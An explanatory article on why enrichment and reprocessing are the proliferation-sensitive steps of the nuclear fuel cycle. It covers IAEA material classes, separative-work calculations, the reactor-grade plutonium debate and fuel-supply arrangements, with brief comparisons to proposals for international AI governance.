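# Enrichment and reprocessing as the controllable steps of the nuclear fuel cycle, and whether AI has an equivalent

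## What are enrichment and reprocessing, and where do they sit in the fuel cycle?

The nuclear fuel cycle is the series of industrial steps from mining uranium to storing or recycling used reactor fuel. Enrichment, one of these steps, raises the share of uranium-235, one form of uranium, above its natural level of 0.7%. Reprocessing, another step, chemically separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. Both serve ordinary power stations, but both can also produce the material at the core of a nuclear weapon, which no other step in the cycle does on its own. Since the 1970s, countries that export nuclear technology have therefore sold the technology for most of the cycle while trying to withhold it for these two steps. Writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the nuclear case, some as a model and some as a contrast.

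### Fission and isotopes

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, while uranium-235 has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 has 146. The number in the name is the sum of protons and neutrons. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically but behave very differently when a neutron hits them.

A uranium-235 nucleus that absorbs a neutron is likely to split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and, on average, 2.45 new neutrons, according to *Physics of Uranium and Nuclear Energy*, a primer from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body. One fission yields about 200 million electronvolts, while burning an atom of carbon yields about four electronvolts. If at least one of the new neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction.

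Among uranium and plutonium isotopes, slow neutrons can split only those with an odd number of neutrons, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239. These isotopes are called "fissile", and uranium-235 is the only one that occurs naturally. Uranium-238 has an even number of neutrons and splits only when the incoming neutron has more than about a million electronvolts of energy, though it may absorb a slower neutron without splitting.

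That neutron capture turns uranium-238 into uranium-239, which soon decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, with 94 protons, and occurs in nature only in traces. Plutonium-239 fissions with slow neutrons, as uranium-235 does, and releases somewhat more neutrons per fission, about 2.9. Over a typical three-year stay in the core, about two-thirds of the plutonium-239 fissions in place, supplying around a third of the reactor's energy. The rest comes out with the used fuel.

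### A tonne of uranium, from mine to storage

The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* gives a material balance for a large, 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full output for a year on fuel containing 4.5% uranium-235. The reactor needs 211 tonnes of natural uranium, so dividing each figure by 211 gives the amount of material at each step per tonne of natural uranium.

| Step | One large reactor, one year | Per tonne of natural uranium |
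|---|---|---|
| Mining | 20,000 to 400,000 t of ore | 95 to 1,900 t |
| Milling | 249 t of uranium oxide | 1.18 t |
| Conversion | 312 t of uranium hexafluoride | 1.48 t |
| Enrichment | 24.3 t of uranium at 4.5%, 187 t of depleted uranium | 115 kg and 885 kg |
| Fuel fabrication | 27.6 t of uranium dioxide | 131 kg |
| Reactor | 8.76 billion kWh of electricity | 42 million kWh |
| Used fuel: uranium oxide | 26 t | 123 kg |
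| Used fuel: fission products | 1 t | 4.7 kg |
| Used fuel: elements heavier than uranium, mainly plutonium | 280 kg | 1.3 kg |

The range for ore is so wide because deposits differ greatly in richness. A mill near the mine crushes the rock, leaches the uranium out, usually with sulphuric acid, and dries it into a concentrate called yellowcake. Mines sell their uranium in this form. A conversion plant then purifies the yellowcake and turns it into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures. The usual enrichment methods work only on a gas.

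At this point the tonne contains about 7 kg of uranium-235 and 993 kg of uranium-238. Chemistry cannot separate the two because they are the same element, so commercial plants use the difference in their mass, which is about 1%. Thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges divide the gas into one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. The richer stream ends up as 115 kg of reactor-grade uranium, including about 5 kg of uranium-235. The other 885 kg, called depleted uranium or "tails", contains the remaining 2 kg. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). A year's fuel takes about 182,000 SWU. At about 50 kWh per SWU, enriching that fuel uses roughly a thousandth of the electricity it will later generate.

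A fabrication plant turns the enriched gas into an oxide powder, presses and bakes it into ceramic pellets, and stacks the pellets in metal tubes. Bundles of these tubes form fuel assemblies, and a reactor core holds between 150 and 250 assemblies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes fresh assemblies as only slightly radioactive.

After 18 to 36 months in the core, used fuel is about 96% uranium, 1% plutonium and 3% waste, most of it intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. The owner can store the fuel and eventually bury it, or reprocess it. World Nuclear News' *A guide* explains that the industry calls the first option an open fuel cycle. Reprocessing closes the cycle. A plant cuts up the fuel rods, dissolves them in acid and recovers the uranium and plutonium for new fuel. The plutonium usually goes into mixed oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides.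 Reprocessing gives a modest return. The World Nuclear Association cites a figure from the French company Areva that eight used assemblies yield one MOX assembly and two-thirds of an enriched-uranium one, saving about 12 tonnes of natural uranium.

The World Nuclear Association's *Impact on demand for nuclear fuel services* estimates that the world's power reactors need about 70,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 2025 capacity.

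### Where the two routes to a bomb leave the civilian path

Friess, Kütt and colleagues write in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that all nuclear explosives need material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, most commonly highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, says in its guide *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024) that the lack of such material is the main constraint on building weapons.

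The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines low-enriched uranium (LEU) in its safeguards glossary as enriched uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium with 20% or more. It classifies HEU and nearly all plutonium as direct-use material, meaning that a bomb-maker could use them without further enrichment or irradiation. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and LEU are indirect-use material.

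The uranium route to a weapon splits from the civilian fuel cycle inside the enrichment plant. The most common type of power reactor uses uranium enriched to 3.5% to 5%, while weapons designers prefer 90% or more. Mining, milling, conversion and the basic enrichment machinery are the same for both, and the Union of Concerned Scientists warns that operators can reconfigure a commercial plant built for low-enriched uranium to produce highly enriched uranium. Enrichment can also be reversed by dilution. Under an agreement with the United States, Russia mixed weapons uranium with depleted uranium, at about one part to 25 or 30, and sold it as reactor fuel. According to the World Nuclear Association, this supplied half of the uranium that American power stations used until 2013.

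The plutonium route branches off after the reactor. Used fuel contains about 1% plutonium, mixed with fission products that are dangerously radioactive to anyone handling it without protection. Only reprocessing can extract the plutonium. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemical methods can separate them, so the Union of Concerned Scientists ranks reprocessing as easier than enrichment. The radiation makes it difficult, because operators must work by remote control behind heavy shielding. The IAEA therefore classes plutonium in used fuel as "irradiated" direct-use material, which would take more time and effort to turn into a weapon than unirradiated material.

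The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the IAEA considers 8 kg of plutonium enough for a first-generation bomb (a benchmark it calls a significant quantity), and one large reactor discharges about thirty times as much each year. Making the separated plutonium into MOX does little to protect it, because fresh MOX contains no fission products and a straightforward chemical process can extract the plutonium again.

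Neither route depends on the other. Some reactors, such as the heavy-water type Canada developed, run on unenriched natural uranium, and their used fuel contains plutonium. A country that chooses the HEU route needs neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant.

### Why a reactor is not a bomb

Reactor fuel contains too few fissile atoms to explode like a nuclear weapon. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, a typical core holds about 60 tons of uranium, of which only about three are uranium-235. At this concentration, the chain reaction needs a moderator, usually water, to slow the neutrons so that uranium-235 captures them far more readily. A weapon has no moderator, so its chain reaction must multiply with fast neutrons in the instant before the material blows itself apart, which requires a much higher share of fissile atoms.

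The reactor also works on a different timescale. Most neutrons emerge at the moment of fission, but 0.66% of those from uranium-235 appear later, as some of the fragments decay; the slowest group has a half-life of about 56 seconds. Engineers design reactors to depend on these delayed neutrons, which slows changes in power enough for neutron-absorbing control rods to correct them. Heat also slows the reaction, because uranium-238 absorbs more neutrons as the fuel warms and, in water-moderated reactors, steam bubbles weaken the moderator. Serious accidents are still possible. At Fukushima, the chain reaction had already stopped when cooling failed an hour after shutdown, but radioactive decay was still producing about 1.5% of the fuel's full-power heat.

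The 20% boundary is less firm than the official categories suggest. Several new reactor designs call for high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% uranium-235. The Union of Concerned Scientists says independent analysis "strongly suggests" that HALEU can be used in a weapon, though in larger quantities than weapons-grade uranium. The group is a long-standing critic of the industry, and its claim contradicts a widespread belief. The dispute does not cover today's ordinary fuel, which contains 5% uranium-235 or less.

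### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system. Its Statute requires it to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity throughout the world", with special regard for poorer regions, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance furthers no military purpose. For the second task it relies on safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that applies in full once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or fuel fabrication. Safeguards are meant to deter states through the risk of early detection, and the agency does not claim that they give absolute assurance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, describes how inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 of the 178 member states and, in serious cases, to the UN Security Council,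 the only one of these bodies that can impose sanctions.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), dated 1 July 1968 and extended indefinitely in 1995, turned this arrangement into a general bargain. Nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to pass on nuclear weapons or help others to acquire them. All other parties promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. Article III does require IAEA safeguards on material that exported equipment processes or produces, and the later "trigger lists" of controlled exports grew out of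 this clause. On a plain reading, a state may own enrichment and reprocessing plants and still comply with the treaty, so any policy of withholding them had to come from the suppliers.

### Separability

Such a policy makes sense only for a technology with high separability, which is the degree to which a supplier can withhold the dangerous part of a technology while sharing its benefits. A country that wants electricity from a reactor can buy fuel assemblies without owning centrifuges, and it can store its used fuel instead of reprocessing it. A supplier can keep a promise to share, like the one in Article IV, with little risk to its security when separability is high. If separability is low, every transfer includes the dangerous part, and the supplier must either refuse or trust the recipient.

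The same condition matters for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI", which academics, companies and political leaders began to make in mid-2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a possible international agency with a double mandate like the IAEA's, to monitor AI and to promote access to its benefits. Its work would be easier if some part of AI were dangerous enough to hold back and narrow enough that the rest remained worth having.

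The preprint *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI has no equivalent of enrichment. It rates nuclear technology as separable because of enrichment, and AI as completely inseparable because civilian and military AI are the same technology in different settings. But an enrichment plant would fail that test too, since the same centrifuges can serve a power station or a weapons programme. The useful division in the nuclear case is between steps, such as the enrichment plant and the reactor. Whether the making of an AI model can be divided in a comparable way is a separate question from whether its uses are civilian or military.

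Research on arms control supports keeping the two questions apart. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how deeply each technology is integrated into the armed forces and the wider economy. They rate military and civilian uses of nuclear technology as hard to distinguish, but argue that states could accept intrusive inspections because the technology has few uses, so an inspector learns little about anything else. They found that arms control agreements had almost never emerged for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons.

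## Why are these two steps the ones that yield bomb material?

Direct-use material that people can handle comes only from enrichment, which yields HEU, or from reprocessing, which separates plutonium from radioactive used fuel. Uranium-233, the one other direct-use material, forms when thorium absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and extracting it also requires a chemical plant. The current IAEA safeguards glossary (2022) also describes a scheme for monitoring separated neptunium and americium. The IAEA Statute does not class either element as nuclear material, but americium at least may be usable in an explosive device. Both form in reactors, so a state would again need a separation plant to collect them.

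### Classes, quantities and times

The IAEA makes two estimates for each kind of nuclear material. The significant quantity is the approximate amount at which the agency cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into a device's metal components.

| Material | Class | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
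|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | Direct-use, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of uranium-233 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same as oxides, other pure compounds, fresh MOX or scrap | Direct-use, unirradiated | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same inside irradiated fuel | Direct-use, irradiated | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| LEU | Indirect-use | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
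| Natural uranium | Indirect-use | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |
| Depleted uranium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |
| Thorium | Indirect-use | 20 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

The quantities for HEU and LEU count only the uranium-235. At 90% enrichment, 27.8 kg of uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235. At 4.5%, about 1.7 tonnes of uranium contains 75 kg.

Reprocessing moves plutonium from the third row to the first or second, which shortens the time from months to weeks or days. Enrichment moves uranium from the lower rows to the top. The other steps change uranium's chemical form or packaging but leave it in the same class. The exception is the reactor, which creates new direct-use material but leaves it inside irradiated fuel.

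For its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that every necessary plant exists, that engineers have tested the processes, and that the non-nuclear parts of the device are ready. It leaves out the time for transport and final assembly. For LEU, the necessary plants must include a working enrichment plant, so a state without one would need far longer than a year.

Inspectors plan their work around both numbers. At each site they want to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted a significant quantity during the accounting period, and to detect any diversion soon enough for other governments to react. The second aim is hard to meet for separated plutonium. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper from the late 1990s, gives the goal for detecting a diversion of unirradiated plutonium as one month and calls its adequacy debatable. A prepared state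 could finish the conversion in less time.

### How much of the work reactor fuel already contains

Enrichment percentages understate how close uranium is to weapons use. By the time a plant has enriched uranium to 4.5%, it has done most of the work needed to reach 90%, even though 4.5 is only a twentieth of 90. The separative work unit (SWU) measures this work. It has the dimensions of a mass, so one SWU is one kilogram of separative work. An MIT course note treats the cost of an enrichment task as directly proportional to the number of SWUs, and this proportionality is why utilities buy enrichment by the SWU.

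The calculation starts from a "value function", which Energy Education's *Separative work unit* sets out in an equivalent form. For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235,

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered it:

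SWU = P·V(xP) + T·V(xT) − F·V(xF)

P, T and F are the masses of the product, the tails and the feed, and xP, xT and xF are their uranium-235 fractions. No uranium disappears, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 must balance as well. Together these conditions fix the amount of feed:

F = P × (xP − xT) / (xF − xT)

Making 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium (0.711%), with tails of 0.3%, takes 0.897 / 0.00411, or 218.2 kg, of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The value function gives 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, before rounding, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. One significant quantity, 27.8 kg at this enrichment, therefore takes about 5,400 SWU and 6.1 tonnes of natural uranium.

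The next table divides that work into stages. It assumes that, when enriching above 4.5%, the plant reduces the uranium-235 in the leftover uranium only to the natural level, then feeds that uranium back in at the start.

| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | SWU done | SWU remaining | Share of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
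| 0.711% (natural) | 140 | 6,060 kg | 0 | 5,360 | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21 | 655 kg | 4,080 | 1,280 | 76% |
| 20% | 4 | 129 kg | 4,930 | 430 | 92% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 42 kg | 5,250 | 110 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 28 kg | 5,360 | 0 | 100% |

About three quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade, at 4.5% uranium-235. The share would be 69% if the plant left 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, or tails, at every stage. The early part takes so much work because enrichment consists largely of removing uranium-238, and natural uranium has 140 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235 (second column). At reactor grade only 21 are left, and the plant has far less material to process, 655 kg instead of six tonnes.

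An operator in a hurry can reduce the work further by wasting uranium. Starting with 49 kg at 60% and accepting tails of 20%, the operator needs only about 60 SWU to reach one significant quantity at 90%, a little over 1% of the original total.

A plant that makes reactor fuel has therefore done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb, and it has ample capacity to do the rest. The 182,000 SWU that go into a large reactor's yearly fuel would produce about 34 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium if applied to natural uranium. This estimate doesn't account for losses or the time needed to rearrange the machines. Both affect a plant's breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade material after deciding to do so.

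The curve also shows a weakness in the IAEA's classes. Uranium at 19.9%, a level HALEU can approach, counts as indirect-use material. It has the same conversion time as natural uranium, three to twelve months, although more than nine-tenths of the work of enriching it to weapons grade has already been done. The agency's "effective kilogram", which helps to decide which sites count as nuclear facilities, also overstates the distance between low-enriched and weapons-grade uranium. It multiplies the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts for 400 times as much as a kilogram at 4.5%, although it takes only about 31 times as much separative work to produce.

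### What separation takes away from used fuel

Plutonium does not require comparable effort to separate isotopes, so the main obstacle is the radiation from the fission products around it. The Australian office believes the need for shielding would make secretly reprocessing used fuel considerably slower and more expensive than working with unirradiated material.

Used fuel is also protected by its bulk. At a plutonium content of about 1%, a significant quantity (8 kg) is spread through about 800 kg of fuel. Reprocessing removes both obstacles. The fission products go into the waste, and the 8 kg of plutonium comes out in a form that workers can handle with modest precautions. Bruno Pellaud, a supporter of plutonium recycling who ran the IAEA's safeguards department in the 1990s, writes in *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (2002) that plutonium is safe to handle under proper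 conditions. That makes separated plutonium easier to handle for a thief as well as for a fuel factory.

The United States developed reprocessing for its bomb programme in the Second World War, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

After the Cold War, American policy used the radiation in used fuel as a benchmark for security. The United States had surplus plutonium from dismantled warheads and wanted to make it no more accessible or attractive for weapons than the plutonium in ordinary commercial used fuel. The Belfer Center's *US Program for Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* calls this goal the "spent fuel standard". One way to meet it was to turn the plutonium into MOX fuel and burn it in a reactor. This in effect reverses reprocessing, because it surrounds the plutonium with fission products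 again.

But this protection weakens with time, because fission products decay much faster than plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The Australian office warned that fuel that spent only a short time in a reactor and many years in storage would need substantially less shielding. It counted 586 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA safeguards at the end of 1996, of which 528 tonnes were in irradiated fuel. About 54 tonnes were already separated and outside reactor cores, equal to some 6,700 significant quantities.

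### Are the significant quantities too high?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that the IAEA sets its benchmarks too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the council's judgement that the values for direct-use material are "not technically valid or defensible". The 8 kg figure fits a first-generation weapon, but a state with more skilled designers could build a bomb with less. If inspectors plan to catch a diversion of 8 kg, such a state might take a useful amount without crossing their threshold.

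The IAEA's significant quantity is an approximate figure, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. It includes an allowance for material unavoidably lost in conversion and manufacture, which helps explain why it is higher than the amount in a finished weapon. But the allowance puts inspectors at a disadvantage, because a diverter who loses little material can make a bomb with less than a significant quantity.

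A second reply is that the IAEA accepted the numbers as guidelines for its safeguards, not as requirements, which the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center itself records. The agency uses them to help decide how much inspection a plant should receive. With a lower number, inspectors would have to look for smaller discrepancies in plants that are already difficult to measure. Some material always stays behind in pipes, filters and equipment, and the IAEA acknowledges that estimates of this "hold-up" are less certain than its usual accounting measurements. This is a sound practical reason not to promise more than inspectors can deliver, but it does not show that 8 kg is the right figure for what a state could use.

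The critics have the stronger technical argument, and the SWU calculation suggests that the benchmark for LEU is also too high. The IAEA counts 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU as one significant quantity, but at 4.5% enrichment that is enough to make about two and a half significant quantities of HEU, before any losses.

The choice of benchmark does not change which steps are dangerous. Separative work is proportional to the amount of product, so halving the significant quantity would halve the 5,400 SWU and leave the 76% unchanged. A lower benchmark would shorten every estimate of the time a state would need to act, which would strengthen the case for restricting both technologies.

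### Can plutonium be denatured?

The second dispute matters more for policy, because one side of it holds that reprocessing can be made fairly safe. It turns on the isotopes of plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs a further neutron and becomes plutonium-240. This isotope sometimes fissions without being struck, which makes a weapon less reliable, and together with other heavy isotopes it adds heat and radiation. The Australian office gives the American grades that specialists generally use:

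| Grade | Plutonium-240 content |
|---|---|
| Weapons-grade | No more than 7% |
| Fuel-grade | More than 7% and less than 19% |
| Reactor-grade | 19% or more |

In typical used fuel from a pressurised water reactor, about 24% of the plutonium is plutonium-240. In used MOX fuel, whose plutonium has been through a reactor twice, the share is about 30% or more.

"Denaturing" plutonium would mean spoiling it for weapons by ensuring that it contains enough of the unwanted isotopes. HEU can be spoiled by diluting it with uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only an enrichment plant can undo the dilution. Plutonium-240 is a much poorer diluent because fast neutrons split every isotope of plutonium. The Australian office cites this fact to explain why the IAEA treats nearly all plutonium alike. The agency exempts only plutonium with at least 80% plutonium-238, far more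 than in any plutonium that a power reactor discharges.

Weapons scientists in the United States have mostly rejected denaturing. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, examined whether a terrorist group or a state on the threshold of a weapon could use plutonium from ordinary power reactors. *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (Mark, 1993) gathered long-public information for policy-makers. Pellaud quotes its conclusion that the difficulties of developing the simplest effective design were "not appreciably greater" than with weapons-grade plutonium.

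The American government came to a similar view when it was deciding what to do with its surplus fissile material. The US Department of Energy's *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage* (1997) says that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient or efficient. According to the department, the main disadvantage of reactor-grade plutonium is that it complicates design, manufacture and handling, more than that it makes the weapon less effective. The department judged the material "weapons-usable, whether by unsophisticated proliferators or by advanced nuclear weapon states". WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites two further statements from the American laboratories, one by a committee of experts in 1996 and one by Robert Selden of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory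 in 1976. Selden called the idea that some plutonium is unsuitable for explosives "fallacious".

Supporters of recycling first dispute the evidence. In 1977 the United States announced that it had successfully tested a device made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and in 1994 it added that the yield was below 20 kilotons. In 1962, however, "reactor-grade" covered all plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240. Pellaud calls the announcement misleading because the plutonium came from Britain, and there is no record of British reactors producing reactor-grade material in the modern sense before then. He puts the plutonium-240 content at about 12%. The Australian office, which has no stake in recycling, also reports suggestions that the material was what specialists would now call fuel-grade. The United States has never published the composition, so the test is weak evidence about the plutonium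 in today's used fuel.

Pellaud also points out that of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, none is known to have used reactor-grade plutonium as now defined. He rates that plutonium "conceivably usable" and plutonium from used MOX "practically unusable", and concludes that recycling reactor-grade plutonium as MOX helps to prevent proliferation. He argues that a state that wanted a bomb would choose a simpler and less visible route such as uranium enrichment, as South Africa and Iraq did. He also quotes Robert Dautray, a leading figure in the French weapons programme, who complained that expert reports cite one another and that no unclassified work rigorously supports the claim that reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons.

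Dautray's complaint is fair, and outsiders cannot settle it because the necessary calculations are secret. But the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Pellaud accepts that a crude explosive device is possible in principle, and the Department of Energy accepts that reactor-grade plutonium is harder to work with. They still disagree about how much the difficulty would deter someone. Past tests are little evidence on this question, because the nuclear-weapon states had better plutonium and naturally used it. American programmes studied ways of upgrading reactor-grade plutonium, which confirms that it was not their first choice. *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons* (Jones, 2018) is concerned with a different kind of state, one that wants a weapon and has nothing better than reactor-grade plutonium. The book's foreword concludes that such a state may see its options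 differently.

The sceptics have a point that treating all plutonium as equally dangerous has a drawback. The Australian office argued that the quarrel over reactor-grade plutonium had distracted attention from the material a diverter would want most, which civilian reactors sometimes produce. In the early 1970s, leaking fuel rods forced the operator of the Dresden-2 power station in the United States to unload the reactor's entire first core early. The core held a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, 89% to 95% of it plutonium-239. In October 1996, used fuel from light-water reactors under IAEA safeguards contained at least 800 kg of plutonium at weapons-grade or the lower end of fuel-grade, or about 100 significant quantities.

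Fast breeder reactors, which make plutonium in a surrounding "blanket" of uranium, would add much more, at about 4% plutonium-240. The office proposed an international ban on separating such material on its own. If a state needed to reprocess it, the plant would first mix it with ordinary used fuel. Japan had already accepted the principle of blending for its own breeder programme.

Blending is the most practical form of denaturing, but it depends on how the owner chooses to run the plant. Reprocessing separates plutonium from other elements chemically, and the chemistry is the same for all plutonium isotopes. A plant that extracts reactor-grade plutonium can therefore also extract weapons-grade plutonium from fuel removed from the reactor early. Even if Pellaud were right about the plutonium in ordinary used fuel, a supplier that sold a reprocessing plant would still be relying on the buyer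 to choose what fuel to put into it.

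## Can a country have nuclear power without either step?

Most countries that run power reactors neither enrich uranium nor reprocess used fuel. World Nuclear Association figures from March 2026, reproduced in Yellow Cake's *Uranium market*, show 438 operable reactors in 31 countries. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011) lists the countries that then had either kind of plant, including military ones. The following count compares that list with today's reactor operators.

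| Group | Number | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors and at least one of the two steps | 12 | Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Japan, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| Power reactors and neither step | 19 | Armenia, Belarus, Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Mexico, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates |
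| At least one of the two steps but no power reactors | 3 | Germany, Israel, North Korea |

Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but still has an enrichment plant. The first row includes Iran, although American and Israeli air strikes hit its enrichment plants in June 2025. Some reprocessing plants have closed since 2011, but the count is unchanged because every country in the first row also had enrichment.

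Some of the 19 countries have large nuclear industries. South Korea has more than 20 reactors, and Ukraine and Canada each have more than ten. Canada's reactors run on natural uranium, so it does not need enrichment. Most of the other countries buy enrichment.

### Buying enrichment

A power company usually pays a separate firm for each step between yellowcake and finished fuel. Yellow Cake, a company that holds uranium for investors, says uranium can take 18 months to get from mine to reactor. Enrichment contracts commonly run for several years, which gives the buyer a planned supply and the enricher enough assured income to invest in new centrifuges.

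Four producers dominate the enrichment market: Russia's Rosatom, the British-Dutch-German company Urenco, France's Orano and the China National Nuclear Corporation. Crux Investor, an investment website, estimates world capacity at about 90 million SWU a year, of which Rosatom has about 27 million.

New enrichment capacity takes years to build. Orano is enlarging its main French plant from 7.5 million to 10 million SWU a year, and the extension is due to start production in 2028, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). Urenco plans to add 2.1 million SWU in the United States. The trade magazine POWER reports that construction should begin in 2029 and the plant should reach full output by 2036.

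Scale is the main economic argument for buying enrichment instead of building a plant. Urenco says it has invested about $5 billion in its American plant, which produces 4.3 million SWU a year. One large reactor needs only about 4% of that output. At Urenco's average cost, a plant sized for one reactor would cost a little over $200 million, but a newcomer could not expect to match that average. It would have to develop or acquire centrifuges, train specialists, and pay for security and licensing, all for a single reactor. McGoldrick concluded that a country with few reactors had little economic reason to build either an enrichment or a reprocessing plant.

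The cost argument against a national enrichment plant weakens as a country's reactor fleet grows. About 24 large reactors would use the whole output of Urenco's American plant, and South Korea's fleet is roughly that size. For such a country, the case against a national plant rests more on proliferation than on cost.

Reprocessing is easier to do without, because a country can store its used fuel. But storage is not permanent disposal. McGoldrick noted in 2011 that no country was yet operating a permanent disposal programme, and that small countries had particular difficulty finding acceptable sites.

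### Sending used fuel back

If the supplier takes used fuel back, the buyer avoids much of the disposal problem and the plutonium leaves the country. As of 2011, Russia was the only state that had offered this service, to customers in Eastern Europe, Finland and Iran. It supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station under an arrangement for returning the used fuel to Russia. Used fuel has to cool before shipment, so some of the plutonium remains at the site for several years.

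Bushehr shows that a supplier can provide nuclear electricity without supplying enrichment or reprocessing technology. But Iran accepted Russian fuel and continued to enrich uranium. Russia had separately invited other states to take part in an enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia. McGoldrick thought this had persuaded Kazakhstan and Ukraine, and possibly Armenia and Mongolia, to refrain from enrichment, but not Iran. Assured fuel removes one reason to build an enrichment plant, but a government may still want one for prestige or for the option of making a weapon.

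Other suppliers would find it hard to copy Russia because importing used fuel is unpopular. Even moving it within a country meets resistance. KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus* quotes a campaigner who opposes Utah accepting nuclear waste from other US states.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns a bank of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for countries whose normal supply fails. It holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The bank opened in October 2019 and completed its stock that December. Donors, including the United States, the European Union and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (a private American organisation), initially pledged $150 million to set it up and run it until 2036.

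A country can buy from the bank only if it meets these conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply, and it cannot obtain LEU on the market or by any other means.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which places all its peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors is not considering any issue about how those safeguards are working in the country.

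The buyer pays the market price, and the IAEA's Director General must approve the sale. The agency then uses the money to replace the stock, according to Power Technology, an industry news site. Buyers do not have to give up enrichment or reprocessing. The United States made giving them up a condition of using its own fuel reserve, but Russia has no such condition for its 120-tonne reserve at Angarsk.

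The bank's 90 tonnes of hexafluoride contain about 61 tonnes of uranium, enough to refuel only one large reactor for two and a half years. A buyer would also need a company to turn the hexafluoride into fuel assemblies for its reactor. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant's operator as saying that no country had asked for any of the bank's uranium since 2019. That may mean the market works well, but it also means nobody has tested the bank in a crisis.

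### When suppliers stop

Governments have had reasons to distrust foreign fuel suppliers. The United States had agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station, but in 1978 Congress required buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. India refused, and France took over the supply in 1982. Russia withheld the first fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station for much of 2007, citing late payments, and began deliveries that December.

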